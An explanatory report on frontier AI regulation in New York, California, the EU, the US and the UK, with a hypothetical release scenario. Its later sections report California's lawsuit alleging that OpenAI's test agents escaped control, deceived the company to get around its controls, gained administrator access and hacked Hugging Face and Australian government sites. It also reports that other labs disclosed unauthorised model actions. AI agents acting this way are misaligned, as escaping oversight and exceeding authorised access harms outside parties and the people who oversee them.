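New York's legislature originally went further, passing a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

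Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, so both states considered prohibiting dangerous releases but enacted disclosure requirements instead.

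Under the ban, a developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model without needing a licence, and the state could then have challenged that judgement in court. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would presumably have argued that its safeguards made the risk reasonable. The ban had no numerical definition of "unreasonable" to settle the matter, but a judge could have rejected OpenAI's argument. Under the final law, a developer that describes a serious risk accurately and follows its own framework can release the model anyway.

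The amendment also changed who has to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. New York's threshold is $500 million a year, the same as California's. These companies must publish and follow frameworks for managing risk, and developers must file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final act omits earlier proposals for outside audits and whistleblower protections. California does protect whistleblowers, which makes it easier for an employee there to reveal that a published report is false.

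New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to a governor's memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that takes longer to make that determination therefore has a later deadline. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write detailed rules. Large developers will pay for its work.

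### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the notice can be due before the model exists.

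Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties only broadly. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

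Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model by the time they place it on the EU market. They may send an interim report first and complete it up to 15 business days later. Officials receive the full versions, while the public gets summaries only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

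| Harm | Deadline after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own standard, but the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

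The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can face the Act's full fine of 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

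As of early December, there appears to be no public order forcing a frontier model off the European market. Such an order would not retrieve copies of an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro that people had already downloaded. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so it mostly does not cover models that only the company's own staff use. It is unclear whether the Act applies when staff use such a model to build products that the company sells in Europe. California has more explicit rules on internal use, but it cannot withdraw a model from the market.

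### Testing by governments before release

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release with developers' consent, and it cannot delay a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the institute finished testing it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, also works through voluntary agreements.

President Trump expanded the American arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It told agencies to develop a classified set of tests within 60 days for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for those models. Developers that take part would give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, but no developer needs the government's permission to release a model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview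 with American lawyers, says that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that the administration shortened the period after industry objected.

A bad test result can still lead a developer to change its plans, as OpenAI did when outside testers found weaknesses. Officials who learn of a danger can also look for another law that lets them act, and they found one ten days after Trump signed the order.

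### An export order as an emergency brake

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rested on export controls, the laws that govern what foreigners may obtain from the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export, which is why the directive covered foreign nationals employed by Anthropic.

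Export control is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release. The directive did not bar Americans from using either model, although Americans can misuse models too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to US citizens with the same safeguards the government considered inadequate.

The government's letter to Anthropic also gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic objected that the order did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation. A company can consistently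 support such a power and object to an order given without reasons, though it will usually find the evidence for withdrawing its own product too weak.

The lawyers Slaughter and May interviewed saw a similar problem in Executive Order 14409, because developers may not know which results will worry officials if the threshold for a covered model is classified. The lawyers also reported concern that a few people in the White House were making these decisions on a personal basis. A voluntary system depends on companies bringing bad news to the government, and they have less reason to do so if the government might respond with an unexplained shutdown that evening.

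### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws.

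Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of this is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to cancel a state's law. But the federal government can influence a state without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. SB 53 was still in force in early December, and New York's start date had not changed.

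Congress could decide whether states can set their own rules. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. Under her proposal, if Congress adopted a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York could presumably keep its 72-hour deadline.

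Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard because conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for small businesses. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because the American laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a provision that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

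Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. It also describes a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to give the government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

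### If Heron turns out to be Critical

Suppose tests on 7 December 2026 show that Heron, the imaginary model, has Critical hacking abilities. Its developer earns more than $500 million a year, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Heron and has signed the EU code. Staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it worldwide on 1 March 2027.

| | When the result arrives | If Heron later causes a serious incident | At release |
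|---|---|---|---|
| California | No immediate report. A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use goes to the Office of Emergency Services on the regular schedule, normally within three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Public report by 1 March |
| New York | Nothing, because the law is not yet in force | From 1 January, 72 hours | Public report by 1 March |
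| EU | No new notice. The notice about computing power was due earlier | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the AI Office by 1 March, or an interim one with the rest within 15 business days |
| US federal government | Nothing, unless the developer has agreed to share results | No duty specific to frontier models | Voluntary access from 30 January |
| UK | Nothing, unless the developer has agreed to share results | No duty specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing |

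None of these laws requires the developer to tell the public about the test result on 7 December, or to tell any official within days. The deadlines depend on how much computing power the developer used, whether something has gone wrong, and when it releases the model. If the developer keeps Heron for its own staff, the public may never learn of the result.

Early disclosure therefore depends largely on a company's willingness to make it. OpenAI warned about Astra almost four weeks before the model's release, though SB 53 would have let it wait until the release to publish a report on the model.

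The state could penalize a developer for continuing to develop a model when the framework it publishes under SB 53 calls for a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for a halt on Critical models until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The penalty would be for breaking a published commitment, so a competitor that had never made that commitment could continue developing an identical model.

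### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

SB 53 is hard to apply to the break-in. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The state might have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The older laws have no such thresholds. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

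Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and deliberately left out safeguards used in its public products. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, but it did not follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and, in June, reached non-public data through Australian government websites.

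The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Some of the state's best evidence comes from OpenAI, which has acknowledged missing signs weeks before the attack. That makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading is a separate question, because a company can sincerely describe a safeguard that later fails. The state will have a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI knew its test environment was weaker than it claimed.

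OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Evidence from other developers supports the claim that the problem is widespread. Meta and Anthropic have disclosed unauthorised actions by their own models, and METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to control models under test (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). But even if other labs face the same danger and use similar controls, OpenAI's precautions may still have been inadequate.

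**What the court could order.** California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000,$$

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The court might count differently, for example by the number of customers who received a misleading statement, and the total could then be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

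The request for an injunction may matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge who ordered this could in effect stop any test or training run that did not meet the conditions, a power SB 53 does not give the attorney general. The order would apply to work inside the company, where the incidents of 2026 happened. However, the state would first have to win, or persuade the judge to act before trial, and no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

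California has a financial reason to be careful with the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

### The fight over information

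The suit arose from a dispute about disclosure. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office complains that the company responded with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri had said in the autumn that OpenAI would provide information about the break-in and its response.

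Alabama had a similar experience. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He asked for safety protocols, records of the models' behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI promised to share a technical report once it finished its own review. In September, *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) reported a complaint that the company had still not handed over everything the state wanted.

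Earlier in August, Marshall and 14 other Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that they also told it to stop all tests of the kind that led to the break-in until it could show it could run them responsibly. OpenAI had already voluntarily paused some of its training by then, but the attorneys general could not force it to do more without a court order.
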